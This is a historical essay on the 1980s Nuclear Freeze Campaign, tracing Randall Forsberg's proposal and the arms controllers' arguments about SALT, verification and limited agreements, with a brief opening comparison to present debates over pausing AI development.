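# The Nuclear Freeze Campaign and the Arms Control Establishment in the 1980s

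## The arms race and arms control before the Freeze

The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign was an American political movement of the early 1980s whose single demand was that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carry them. People called both the demand and the movement "the Freeze". The Reagan administration, which was building new weapons, opposed it. The Freeze also divided arms controllers, meaning the officials, former negotiators, scientists and academics who had spent two decades working out limits on nuclear forces with Moscow. Most of them shared the campaigners' goal of making nuclear war less likely, but the dispute was over whether to stop everything at once or to negotiate limits on some weapons while both sides went on building others. People who worry about artificial intelligence now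 have a similar dispute, with some wanting to halt development and others preferring company safety rules and managed competition.

### The weapons

By 1980 the two superpowers had some 50,000 nuclear warheads between them. Negotiators cared most about the strategic ones, those that could reach the other superpower's homeland, which were carried in three ways. Land-based missiles were the most accurate and could reach their targets in about half an hour, but they sat in fixed underground silos, so the other side knew where to aim. Missiles on submarines were less accurate but very hard to find. Bombers took hours to arrive and had to get past air defenses, though a president could call them back.

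In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a new medium-range missile that could hit targets across Europe but could not cross the Atlantic. In December 1979 the NATO allies decided to respond by deploying American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Europe from 1983.

On the usual account, the threat of retaliation kept the peace because neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. Two technical changes of the 1970s seemed to weaken this deterrent. Missiles became accurate enough to destroy a hardened silo, and engineers learned to put several warheads, called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), on one missile and send each to a different target.

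A hypothetical example shows why the combination caused alarm. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker must aim two warheads at each enemy silo to be fairly sure of destroying it. The attacker then needs 2,000 warheads. If each missile carries only one, the attacker has too few for the attack. If each carries ten, the attacker can launch 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve, so striking first might seem advantageous. Specialists call a weapon that can destroy enemy missiles in their silos a counterforce weapon.

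Submarines at sea would still have survived such an attack, and experts argued throughout the 1980s about how much the danger to silos mattered. The worry was less about a surprise attack than about a crisis, when a government that expected to lose its missiles within half an hour would be tempted to fire them on warning, before it knew whether the warning was real. President Carter told Congress in 1980 that if American weapons threatened Soviet silos, launching on warning was "perhaps the least expensive but the most potentially destabilizing and dangerous" response open to Soviet leaders. *The freeze and the counterforce race*, a 1983 paper by the Princeton arms control specialists Feiveson and von Hippel, quoted the passage.

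### Arms control as a profession

In the 1950s the official goal of most nuclear diplomacy was disarmament. Around 1960 a group of mostly American academics proposed a more modest goal. Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin, a political scientist, gave the idea its standard form in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They argued that even enemies who agree on nothing else share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, so they can cooperate on military matters to make war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and less expensive to prepare for. Disarmament was one way to do this, but not always a good one. A missile on a submarine, for instance, might make both sides safer, because nobody has to fire it in a hurry. People who accepted this reasoning would judge each weapon by its effect on the risk of war, without assuming that fewer or older weapons were better.

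In 1961 the Kennedy administration set up the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to find ways to halt the arms race. The agency's later history of its work under President Johnson describes the profession's daily life. The agency's director sat on a Committee of Principals with the Secretaries of State and Defense, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the heads of the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission. This committee argued over every American proposal before it went to an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva (seventeen in practice, as France stayed away). Scientists outside government supplied ideas and sometimes moved in and out of official posts.

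In 1962 both superpowers brought plans for complete disarmament to Geneva but could not agree on one. The Soviet Union would let inspectors watch the destruction of weapons but not search for hidden ones, and the United States thought such searches essential. The two sides also disagreed about what to cut first, since eliminating nuclear missiles early would have left the Soviet Union with the larger conventional army. So the negotiators increasingly turned to "collateral" measures, single steps that did not depend on a wider disarmament agreement.

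The test ban talks show how disputes over inspection limited arms control agreements. In 1958 the United States initially asked for 20 on-site inspections a year, to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. By April 1963 the Americans and the British had come down to seven, but the Soviets would not accept more than three. In August 1963 the three governments instead signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where inspectors were not needed, and allowed underground testing to continue.

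This was an achievement, but it was also the kind of bargain that later drove people to the Freeze. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg* (1987), Forsberg, the researcher who would start the campaign, said that public pressure had got the fallout out of the milk, but weapons designers had continued testing new bombs underground.

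### Freeze proposals from inside the establishment

Government officials were the first to formally propose a freeze, before the campaign began. In late 1963 the arms control agency wanted to propose a 30 percent cut in missiles and bombers. It lost that argument within the government, but the discussion led to a freeze proposal instead. President Johnson announced the proposal on January 21, 1964, in the *Statement by the President on the Reopening of the Geneva Disarmament Conference* (1964), which asked both sides to explore "freezing the numbers and kinds of their strategic nuclear vehicles", defensive as well as offensive.

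In June 1964, officials were still working out the terms of the freeze. According to the State Department's *Summary of Actions* from a meeting of the Committee of Principals, they had not settled what controls to put on launchers, how far to restrict research and prototype testing, which missile defenses to count, or whether spot inspections needed surveillance from the air. The arms control agency was more willing than the CIA or the Defense Department to rely on what American intelligence could see from outside. The Principals did agree that the freeze must allow for a nuclear force that NATO was planning to share among its members.

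The Soviets attacked that exception. They also objected to inspectors, whom they called "NATO spies", as Time magazine reported from Geneva that year. At the end of July a British minister told Parliament in a written answer (Hansard, 1964) that there had been no progress because "the Russians still will not accept the proposal". The simpler objection behind these was that the United States was well ahead and a freeze would have kept it there. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, a chapter from a background volume on arms control, gives this as Moscow's reason for refusing, and the arms control agency's own history largely agrees. Eighteen years later President Reagan turned down a freeze for the same reason, arguing that the Soviet Union was ahead.

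By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had reached rough nuclear parity with the United States. That removed the main obstacle of 1964, and senators saw a chance to stop the MIRV, which both countries were about to acquire. In 1969 Edward Brooke, a Massachusetts Republican, proposed a mutual moratorium on testing and deploying MIRVs, and some forty senators backed it. The moratorium had to begin before flight tests were finished, because satellites can count silos but not the warheads on each missile. Once one country had completed its tests, the other would have to assume that its rival's missiles carried MIRVs. One of Brooke's supporters therefore argued in the Congressional Record that stopping the final tests was the key to a self-enforcing agreement.

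The following spring, Brooke and another Republican, John Cooper of Kentucky, brought a broader resolution, Senate Resolution 211, to the floor. It urged the president to propose that both countries immediately suspend further deployment of all strategic nuclear weapons, offensive and defensive. The Democratic leadership supported it. In a statement printed in the Congressional Record (1970), its policy committee argued that both countries already had enough weapons, by their own and each other's estimates, and that new ones could upset the balance and complicate the negotiations just beginning. The Senate passed the resolution 72 to 6 in April 1970.

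The Senate's 1970 call for a halt did not bind the president, and Nixon did not act on it. The United States began deploying missiles with MIRVs that same year, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hearings* (1982) took up the new freeze proposal. The chairman, Alton Frye of the Council on Foreign Relations, opened by reading from the old Senate committee report and asked the panel to consider whether the country would have been safer had anyone taken the Senate's advice. The question was awkward for anyone worried about silos, because the Soviet missiles that alarmed Washington in 1980 were of the kind that a halt in 1970 might have prevented.

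### What SALT limited and what it left alone

The senators had hoped to influence the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. Both depended on national technical means, the satellites, radars and other devices a state uses to monitor a treaty from outside the other's territory. This avoided the old dispute over inspectors, but negotiators could limit only what they could count from a distance, which meant silos and submarine launch tubes.

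The first agreement limited missile defenses to 200 interceptors on each side, and later to 100, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The second, a five-year Interim Agreement, was a kind of freeze. It held both sides to the missile launchers they already had or were building and prohibited new silos. But a country could add submarine missiles if it retired older launchers, and it could replace old missiles with newer ones, which arms controllers call modernization, as long as the launchers stayed within set dimensions, according to a summary titled *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The agreement didn't cover bombers or limit the number of warheads on each missile, so both countries could, and did, multiply their warheads while keeping their launcher totals steady.

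SALT II took seven more years. In November 1974 President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which a smaller number could be missiles carrying MIRVs. In March 1977 Carter tried to replace this agreement with much deeper cuts. The encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* attributes his failure to abandoning the earlier basis for agreement, and the negotiators returned to limits close to Ford's numbers. The treaty that Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979 set the ceiling at 2,400, falling to 2,250, and allowed 1,320 of these to be missiles with MIRVs or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. It also let each side build one new type of land-based missile. Days before the signing, the Carter administration had approved full development of the American one, the MX, which would carry ten warheads accurate enough to threaten Soviet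 silos.

As its defenders would argue, the SALT treaty probably capped a Soviet build-up that might otherwise have gone much further. This doesn't really contradict Forsberg's complaint that it "essentially codified the next generation of nuclear weapons" for both countries.

In the Senate, opposition came instead from members who thought the SALT II treaty gave Moscow too much. In the late summer of 1979, a dispute broke out over Soviet troops in Cuba, who turned out to have been there for years. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. The full Senate never voted on it, although both governments largely observed its limits for several years.

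### Forsberg and the Call

Randall Forsberg came to arms control by accident. She graduated from Barnard College in 1965, married a Swede, moved to Stockholm, and in 1968 took a temporary job as a typist at a peace research institute that the Swedish government had recently founded. By her account, she could not believe what she was typing, which showed that everything one needed to know about the world's arsenals was in published sources and that nobody at the negotiating table was seriously trying to reverse their growth. She stayed on and became an editor and researcher. In 1974, according to the Arms Control Association's *In Memoriam*, she moved to Boston to begin a doctorate in arms control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

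This was standard training for the profession, and the normal next step was a government job, but Forsberg decided against one. She wanted to know as much as the officials did and to "turn my expertise outward instead of inward", toward activists, teachers and journalists. From 1975 she was speaking regularly to peace groups, and she thought they were wasting their effort. Some were campaigning against a single new weapon, while others wanted total disarmament. She came to believe that the small demands did not move people and the utopian ones put them off.

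In December 1979 she put this to about 600 people in a ten-minute speech in Louisville, at the annual meeting of Mobilization for Survival, an antinuclear coalition. The coalition's groups were already campaigning for a moratorium on American nuclear weapons production. The historian Lawrence Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that she advised them to extend it to the Soviet Union, saying most Americans would then agree. She had earlier wanted to pair the freeze with an end to military intervention abroad, but she left that out of this speech.

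The organizers asked Forsberg for a written proposal, and she began drafting it that month. Her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" proposed a freeze by both superpowers as the first step toward reductions. Her new Institute for Defense and Disarmament Studies published it in April 1980 with three religious peace organizations (the American Friends Service Committee, Clergy and Laity Concerned, and the Fellowship of Reconciliation). They asked 40 or 50 national peace groups to reprint it and pass it to their local chapters. Several hundred thousand copies went out by the end of the year, but the press almost entirely ignored it.

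Forsberg always insisted that Reagan had not caused the movement, and it did begin under Carter, after the Senate balked at a treaty she considered weak. In explaining why the movement later grew so large, the National Academies' chapter gives considerable weight to the Reagan administration's early remarks about fighting and surviving a nuclear war.

She and a fellow activist, George Sommaripa, had drawn up a plan that ran to 1984. The campaign would first win over the peace groups, then the big interest groups, then the general public, and only then enter electoral politics. Local enthusiasts in western Massachusetts ignored the schedule and, to the leadership's dismay, put the proposal on the November 1980 ballot, where it won. In March 1981 the peace groups held the first national conference at Georgetown University in Washington and adopted the Freeze as their common strategy. They chose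 Randy Kehler as national coordinator. He had helped run the Massachusetts campaign and had been a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War. East Coast peace groups offered the campaign office space, but the organizers wanted a headquarters in the middle of the country and chose St. Louis.

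## The Freeze campaign's case for stopping first

In the Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race, Forsberg proposed "a mutual freeze on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons". The same sentence extended the halt to any missiles or new planes whose main purpose was to carry such weapons. *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group that thought the idea dangerous, reprinted the wording. Forsberg presented the halt as a first step, with reductions to follow.

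The campaign wanted both sides to stop building nuclear weapons before they negotiated reductions. Paul Warnke, Carter's former chief SALT negotiator and a Freeze supporter, told the Federation of American Scientists hearing in September 1982 that "you have to stop first before you can go into reverse". The Reagan administration wanted to keep building new weapons while it negotiated reductions. In a letter to House members that is now in the Reagan Library, the campaign summarized this approach as "we need to build more weapons before we can have fewer".

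Campaigners also thought the early 1980s were an unusually good time to stop. They held that the American and Soviet arsenals were roughly equal, so neither country would lose by a halt. Their executive committee called this "an historic and unprecedented opportunity" in a reply to Reagan printed in The Texas Observer (1982). Campaigners expected the opportunity to pass once the next weapons arrived. Feiveson and von Hippel counted more than 10,000 new warheads in American plans, and planners expected each to be able to destroy a Soviet silo. In her November 1982 Scientific American article, *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze*, Forsberg argued that keeping out such counterforce weapons would lower the risk of a government launching its missiles because of a false warning.

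### What would stop and what could go on

The campaign never issued an authoritative list of terms, as the National Academies noted. The closest equivalent is Forsberg's account in the Call, the magazine article and her testimony at the September 1982 hearing.

At the hearing Carl Duckett, who had run science and technology at the CIA, asked Forsberg what she meant by "production". He pointed out that it might mean only the final assembly of a bomb, or the manufacture of hundreds of components. She said the Freeze would end three stages of production. The first was producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials that make a nuclear explosion possible, except for uranium to fuel naval reactors. The second was manufacturing the nuclear parts, meaning the trigger and the hydrogen fuel parts. The third was assembling those parts with the rest of the warhead. She concentrated on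 the nuclear parts because they have the fewest other uses.

The freeze proposal banned making warheads as well as producing new fissile material, because each country could otherwise have built newer models from its large existing stock or from material recycled from old warheads.

The Freeze would also end nuclear test explosions, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty still allowed. Its supporters argued that designers could not make significant advances without tests, so a test ban would stop most of the competition to build better weapons.

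For missiles, the halt covered flight tests, production and deployment. The ban on flight tests was also meant to discourage a first strike. Supporters argued that without any tests, both sides would slowly lose confidence that they could carry one out. A government planning a first strike has to be confident that nearly all its missiles will work and land very close to their targets, while a government planning to retaliate against cities can tolerate much more doubt. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who had long advised the government on weapons, told the Federation of American Scientists hearing that a complete ban went too far. He didn't think a country could rely on its submarine missiles without firing one occasionally. He also expected engineers to get around a ban by making military rockets more like the ones that launch satellites.

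The rule for aircraft was narrower. Neither country could test, build or deploy new types of aircraft designed mainly to deliver nuclear weapons, or add more of the existing types. The United States could keep its B-52 bombers but not build the planned B-1.

Forsberg exempted submarines because they wear out after about 30 years. A country could replace an old one as long as the new one carried missiles of an existing type. So the United States could have kept building Trident submarines to replace older ones, but could not have put the more accurate Trident II missile in them.

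Everything else could be repaired or, if necessary, replaced with the same model. Supporters thought this would remain practical for a long time. The Air Force had received its last B-52s between 1960 and 1962 and expected them to fly through the 1990s. The National Academies chapter gives the supply of spare parts as the only limit on the bombers' life, and manufacturers could reopen production lines for those parts. Crews could keep missiles working by replacing worn guidance components and computers.

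Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen in thermonuclear warheads, was the awkward case. Half of it decays in about 12 years, so a warhead loses roughly a quarter of its tritium in five. Forsberg therefore allowed each side to keep assembling tritium components and to run "perhaps one military reactor", a phrase Fifth Estate's *The Freeze–Too Little, Too Late* (1983) quoted from her article.

Although she campaigned for disarmament, she planned carefully for keeping nuclear weapons in working order because she wanted negotiators to choose which forces shrank first. Weapons wear out at different rates, so without maintenance the cuts would depend on which parts happened to fail first, and a country might lose its safest weapons while keeping its most dangerous.

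"Dual-capable" weapons, such as fighter-bombers and cruise missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, were the hardest to define. Supporters offered three ways to deal with them. Both countries could keep building them for conventional use only, though compliance would be hard to verify. They could build new ones only to replace old ones, one for one. Or the agreement could ignore the aircraft and missiles and rely on the ban on new warheads. The Freeze did not cover conventional air defenses or anti-submarine weapons.

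Fifth Estate, a radical newspaper, complained that the simple demand had turned out to be a complicated arms control proposal full of loopholes. This seems unfair for most of the exemptions, which only kept existing forces going. The complaint is stronger for cruise missiles, because the Reagan administration planned to deploy thousands of them and the campaign never settled on one rule for them.

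### Five to ten years

Duckett also did not see how anyone could limit the quality of missile guidance without severely restricting civilian space programs. Forsberg replied that a government could not easily put such technology into its missiles without a large, expensive and visible program of testing and production. Inspectors might also watch missile maintenance, at random or at times announced in advance.

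She also said that the Freeze was "not intended to produce a regime that would last forever." It would last five or ten years while the two countries negotiated reductions. Some secret upgrading of old weapons would not change much in that time, and refusing a freeze because of it would be "throwing out the baby with the bathwater." Negotiators could do their best in the first round and write stricter limits later. Duckett agreed that no sensible arms agreement could be indefinite.

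Garwin thought a fixed term would put pressure on both sides to break out of a freeze when it ended rather than renew it. If the freeze covered only deployment, he said, they would spend the term manufacturing weapons to deploy afterward. If it also covered manufacturing, they would spend the term developing new designs.

The campaign had a fairly good answer to the first half of this. A ban on production would leave no stockpile waiting when the freeze expired, which is one reason Forsberg insisted on covering production even though it is harder to monitor than deployment. A ban on testing partly answered the second half, because designers would have drawings and untested components but no proven weapon. But the proposal contained no schedule of reductions that would make those drawings useless, so if ten years of talks produced nothing, the competition could resume. The campaign could fairly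 reply that without a freeze the same weapons would have been in service for most of those ten years.

### The objection to SALT

Forsberg had watched SALT for a decade as a researcher, and she objected to its method. She did not think more patient diplomats would have done much better.

In *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) explained that SALT mostly limited launchers because they were easier to monitor than the weapons themselves. A limit on silos does little to stop a country from improving the missiles it puts in them.

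Governments also chose the ceilings with their own building plans in mind. In her 1987 interview in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Forsberg said that traditional arms control fitted numbers "like a glove" around the production of new types of weapons. She meant this when she charged that SALT II had codified the next generation of weapons on both sides. The treaty limited how far each country could build up, she said, but "it didn't eliminate any new weapons."

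She was right that the treaty allowed new weapons, including the MX, but she was less fair about its numerical limits. Lowenthal and Freedman pointed out that the final ceiling would have reduced Soviet launchers significantly, and that the treaty contained some restrictions on quality. But a government that has to give up launchers will presumably give up its oldest ones, so its force could become more threatening even as the total falls.

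Limiting one kind of weapon also shifted money and engineers to others. After the 1972 agreement limited launchers, both countries put more warheads on each missile. SALT II limited missiles with multiple warheads, and by the early 1980s American plans included thousands of cruise missiles. Freeze supporters told the National Academies that any agreement that permitted modernization or left out a class of delivery vehicle would let the arms race continue, or even speed up, in whatever remained legal.

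Warnke told the hearing that when he served in the Carter administration, some officials had wanted to propose an end to the production of fissile material but could not get agreement. He thought the same obstacle remained in 1982, because support for cruise missiles was strong and a government planning to build thousands of warheads would not agree to stop making the material for them. The test ban had run into a similar objection.

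I think the campaign's best argument for stopping everything at once came from Warnke, a negotiator. Arms controllers usually assumed that small agreements were easier to get than large ones, but in his experience each small agreement threatened some weapons program and gave its supporters a reason to block it. If both governments had already given up new types of weapons, they would have had much less reason to keep testing warheads or making plutonium.

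The slow pace of negotiation was another problem. SALT II took seven years to negotiate, and weapons designers kept working in the meantime. An essay in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1983) argued that a moratorium would let negotiators "keep ahead of technological developments", as the pause in testing before the 1963 treaty had done. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Scientists' Declaration on the Nuclear Arms Race* made much the same complaint, that talks moved slowly while competition in new delivery systems continued unhindered.

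Forsberg's last objection was about how talks affected the public. In a second interview, for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, she said that Americans became frightened when communication with Moscow broke down, but once talks were under way, they felt that "the situation is relatively more under control" and became less active. A government could therefore keep people calm by negotiating, even if it was still building weapons.

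She offered no survey evidence for this, but the timing fits. Lowenthal and Freedman also thought that the growing fear of war in 1982 might be related to the absence of strategic arms talks. But if talks do make war less likely, people are right to feel calmer, so the objection only works for someone who already accepts the rest of her case against SALT.

### A demand of the right size

Forsberg designed the proposal to attract people as well as to stop weapons. "It had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people," she told Time for its article *Thinking About The Unthinkable*. In 1979 she had joined a Quaker delegation to the Soviet Union to find out whether a moratorium was feasible. According to a history on publisher Macmillan's website, she came home and revised the idea to appeal to mainstream Americans.

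She had already concluded that the peace groups were asking for either too little, by opposing a single weapon, or too much, by seeking full disarmament. Demands on the United States alone also put people off, and hearing different demands from different groups confused them. A halt by both superpowers fell between the two extremes, and nobody could call it surrender because it applied to both sides.

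She had also noticed that when activists talked only about the effects of nuclear war, audiences became depressed and felt powerless. So she wanted every account of the danger to come with a concrete step that people could work for.

Forsberg ended the Call by asking local activists to take it to town councils, garden groups, Kiwanis clubs and school boards, and to collect endorsements that would eventually reach Washington. This suited a proposal that people could judge without technical training. Garden club members who could hardly assess a sublimit on missiles with multiple warheads could easily have an opinion on whether both countries should stop.

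Some state campaigns also argued that a freeze would save money. The Michigan ballot measure urged Congress to move the savings to civilian use, and New Jersey's mentioned human needs and lower taxes. Lowenthal and Freedman estimated that a freeze would affect at least $14.47 billion of the $23.1 billion the administration wanted for strategic forces in 1983. They called the possible saving that year significant but quite limited.

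There is some evidence that Forsberg had judged the public correctly. Sojourners recalled that the districts in western Massachusetts that approved the Freeze in November 1980 also voted for Reagan. Forsberg saw no contradiction, because she thought people wanted to feel good about their country again and did not consider an arms race necessary for that. She counted a few hundred local peace groups in the late 1970s and 5,000 by 1986. This growth doesn't prove that the size of the demand was responsible, since she also gave some credit to Reagan officials who talked about surviving a nuclear war. The Heritage Foundation instead explained the votes by saying that people had used a yes-or-no question to express a general hope.

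Forsberg hoped for much more than the Freeze. Smith (2018), in *Randy Forsberg and the Quest for Peace on Earth*, describes her belief that people might eventually abolish war, as they had abolished slavery. Forsberg told WGBH that getting rid of nuclear weapons would take at least 25 years and perhaps more than 50. She chose a moderate demand because she thought the later stages were impossible without it.

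### Whether the two arguments need each other

Whether stopping at parity was safer than building more did not depend on a mass movement's support. President Johnson proposed a version of a freeze in 1964 and the Senate endorsed another in 1970, with no national campaign behind either.

At the 1982 hearing, von Hippel suggested an initial freeze made up of measures diplomats had already worked on, including SALT II, the test ban and the cutoff of fissile material. Garwin, a skeptical physicist, thought governments could complete this package in a couple of months if they wished, while a comprehensive freeze would first need about two years of technical study. He and the organizer agreed that even the package would require political pressure and confidence that it served the national interest.

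The political argument depended more heavily on the strategic one. People liked the Freeze because it seemed fair, and it was fair only if the two sides were about equal. The Heritage Foundation cited two decades of surveys in which Americans opposed any nuclear agreement that would leave their country behind. If most voters had come to believe Reagan's claim of Soviet superiority, a bilateral halt would have lost much of its appeal.

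Some arms controllers thought the movement could be useful even if its proposal was unworkable, because it would push Reagan to negotiate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982) suggested that the Freeze might become a nuclear "right to life" movement, able to punish legislators who opposed it.

Forsberg's account of public opinion gives a reason to doubt that this could last. If people relax once talks begin, a president can quiet the movement by opening talks and then keep building weapons. To resist this, supporters would have to understand and care about the difference between negotiating and halting the buildup. But many had joined because the demand was simple, and had never needed to think about that difference.

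Although the bilateral demand made the Freeze acceptable to many voters, it also left the proposal's fate largely to Reagan, who opposed it. Congress could have stopped an American missile by refusing to fund it, but a mutual freeze needed Soviet agreement, which only the president could negotiate. Forsberg acknowledged in her 1987 interview that Congress could hardly change the direction of nuclear policy over a president's head.

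## The arms controllers' case for limited agreements

Many arms controllers doubted that even a willing president could have negotiated a mutual freeze in time to matter. Steven Miller, assistant director of Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs, set out their doubts in *The Freeze Debate Heats Up* in March 1982, the month the proposal reached Congress. He wrote that the idea had "a deceptive simplicity" and that its supporters had not made clear what carrying it out would involve.

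Miller thought the White House exaggerated Soviet strength. He noted that a halt would at first have favored the United States, because the Soviet Union was already deploying new missiles while most new American weapons would not arrive until the mid- to late 1980s. But negotiators would have to turn a very broad demand into specific rules, and he expected that process to be "as long and tangled as SALT."

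### Living with the weapons

Another group at Harvard wrote the best-known popular statement of the profession's outlook. In June 1982 the university's president, Derek Bok, proposed an objective report to educate the public about nuclear issues. Five professors (Albert Carnesale, Paul Doty, Stanley Hoffmann, Samuel Huntington and Joseph Nye) and a graduate student, Scott Sagan, took on the job as the Harvard Nuclear Study Group. They soon decided they could not keep their own opinions out of it. "You can't leave the reader dangling on the issues," Hoffmann told the student newspaper, according to Lane's *Ivy Students, Faculty Split on Nukes*.

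*Living with Nuclear Weapons* (1983) started from the premise that nobody could get rid of the bomb, because unless countries trusted each other completely, each would be tempted to rearm in secret. It argued that regaining American superiority was just as unrealistic, and called the hope for either one "atomic escapism", a phrase quoted in Wilson Quarterly's *Research Reports*. The book compared living with the bomb to juggling. Even a very skillful juggler will eventually drop a ball, but given enough time he can bring the game to a careful end.

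Arms control suited this outlook because it didn't require much trust. In 1959, when relations were still very bad, the superpowers had agreed to keep military activity out of Antarctica. The group thought such agreements worked because neither side was far ahead in the areas they covered, and because satellites later let each side check on the other. It therefore looked for more subjects of this kind. It liked the idea of freezing the number of strategic warheads, which it put at about 11,000 on each side. It also wanted to limit antisatellite weapons and cruise missiles before either country had a lead to protect.

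Nye had already explained to *Time* why he didn't think the Freeze was the right idea. The interview is in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement*, a collection of press articles for members of Congress. He said that the type of weapon mattered more in a crisis than the number, and that a freeze might prevent both countries from replacing dangerous types with safer ones. The study group was also wary of Reagan's proposed deep cuts. If the United States gave up half its weapons, an attacker might need to find and sink fewer than ten submarines. But the group thought "serious efforts to achieve various partial freezes" might help.

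The group's position on cruise missiles shows why campaigners distrusted this approach. The group considered them a promising subject for mutual limits, but Lane reported that it also favored developing both air-launched and sea-launched versions. By the time diplomats agreed on a limit, the United States might well have had the lead that the group hoped to prevent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Arms Control Scams* (1983) complained that arms control had become "the gift wrapping in which new weapons procurement is presented to the public." The editorial was referring to Reagan's missile defense plan, but its complaint also applies to the group's position on cruise missiles.

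This dispute rested on a disagreement about how long the existing system could last. The Harvard Crimson's *Deterrence, the 'Freeze,' the Future* records a discussion between Michael Mandelbaum, who wrote on nuclear strategy, and the historian Martin Sherwin. Mandelbaum said that solving the problem of nuclear weapons would require transforming international politics, perhaps by creating a world government. He didn't expect that in his lifetime, so he thought the remaining task was to manage the weapons, which could still include drastic cuts. Sherwin said he would gladly keep the existing system if he believed it would preserve peace for thousands of years, but he feared that the arms race was putting "too much weight on the camel's back".

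The case for limited agreements depended heavily on the yearly risk of nuclear war. If the risk was one in a thousand, the chance of a war within fifty years was about 5 percent, and a slow series of small agreements looked reasonable. If it was one in a hundred, the chance was about 40 percent. Nobody could measure the risk, so people who agreed on nearly every technical fact could still disagree about how urgent it was to stop the arms race.

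### The hearings and the missing studies

The Federation of American Scientists held hearings in a Senate office building on September 21 and 22, 1982, to find out how much of the arms race could be frozen. Its director, Jeremy Stone, said that public interest in the Freeze obliged specialists to give the idea far more attention than they had. He assumed that only part of the arms race could be frozen, and he wanted a transcript that would show which weapons an agreement could cover, for how long, and what reductions would follow.

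The Federation had Frye's panel of experts question Forsberg, Garwin, Warnke and Robert Dean, a State Department official who presented the administration's objections. The panel included Duckett, von Hippel, the former arms control official Adrian Fisher, and Dimitri Simes, a Soviet-born political scientist. Most panelists did not belong to the Federation, which had not chosen them for their views on the Freeze.

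Simes asked Garwin whether a comprehensive freeze would still be unfeasible if good will suddenly appeared in both Washington and Moscow. "Unfeasible because we have not done the studies already," Garwin replied. He thought the American studies would take about two years. He wanted Soviet specialists to work on them too, so the two sides could compare their methods of analysis. The arms control agency could manage the work, but only if the government wanted it done.

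Garwin told the Federation of American Scientists panel that any reasonable freeze would reduce the pressure on governments to launch their missiles while under attack. But his two years covered only the studies that would come before negotiations. If the studies had begun in early 1983 and the negotiations had taken as long as those for SALT II, the treaty would have been ready around 1992. By then the new American missiles would have been in service for years, and a freeze would have let the United States keep the weapons it was meant to prevent.

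Warnke's experience suggests this estimate is too pessimistic. He told the hearing that the talks on a complete test ban had begun with three major problems, and that the Soviets had given way on all three by the end of 1977. Other obstacles remained, but he thought negotiators could have overcome them with more enthusiasm for arms control. If he was right, much of the delay in earlier talks came from governments that were not sure they wanted an agreement.

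In December 1983 the campaign decided to press Congress to suspend money for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles and antisatellite weapons, as long as the Soviet Union stopped the same activities. Diplomats would negotiate the rest of the freeze during this moratorium. This was a fairly good answer to the objection about time, but it conceded something to the arms controllers, since the campaign was now asking for the easier parts first and leaving most limits on production for later.

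Garwin feared that a country might spend a fixed-term freeze preparing for its end, and Duckett described how this could happen. Engineers could test a new guidance system at length in a space program without trying it on a military missile. Once the freeze ended, the country might have the system in production within months. Duckett did not consider this a reason to give up on a freeze, but he did not know how to guard against it with certainty.

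Limited agreements had the same weakness. The United States and the Soviet Union could add warheads even while the Interim Agreement of 1972 was in force.

The Federation held two more rounds of hearings. It called the second "Freeze SALT II and Shrink", which was close to von Hippel's suggestion to build a first freeze from existing agreements. At the third, in March 1983, witnesses discussed individual parts of the freeze, such as the test ban and the end of fissile material production.

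### Whether a total ban is simpler to write

Freeze supporters argued that a broader treaty need not be longer. They told the National Academies that negotiators who permit some of an activity have to define exactly what is allowed, while a treaty that bans all of it needs no quotas and fewer definitions.

Warnke gave two good examples of why a complete ban can be easier to verify than a partial one. The superpowers had signed an agreement limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, and they could argue endlessly about whether an explosion had exceeded the limit. Under a complete ban, they would only have to ask whether there had been an explosion. Similarly, engineers usually test new submarine missiles from launch sites on land, so a treaty that banned only tests of land-based missiles would need rules for telling the two kinds apart, while a ban on all flight tests would not.

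Partial limits can require difficult decisions about which weapons to count, as SALT II did. The Soviet Union used its Bear and Bison aircraft for reconnaissance and naval missions as well as bombing, so negotiators had to work out complicated rules for which ones counted as heavy bombers. They also argued at length over whether a newer plane, the Backfire, had enough range to count.

Because the Freeze was not a total ban, negotiators would still have had to decide which aircraft were designed mainly to deliver nuclear weapons and when a repaired missile became a new one. If they had also accepted Garwin's advice to permit occasional test firings, they would have needed a rule to distinguish a routine check from a test of something new.

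Even a small exemption, such as Forsberg's for the highly enriched uranium in naval reactors, could require a lot of work. Anthony Fainberg, a specialist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, said at the hearing published as the Federation of American Scientists' *Going Beyond a Minimal Freeze* (1983) that each country would want proof that the other's submarine fuel was not going into warheads. The two might draw the fuel from existing stocks, or allow safeguards at some of their enrichment plants. Von Hippel hoped that less enriched uranium could be used instead, but Fainberg was not sure that the Navy could use it without losing power or endurance.

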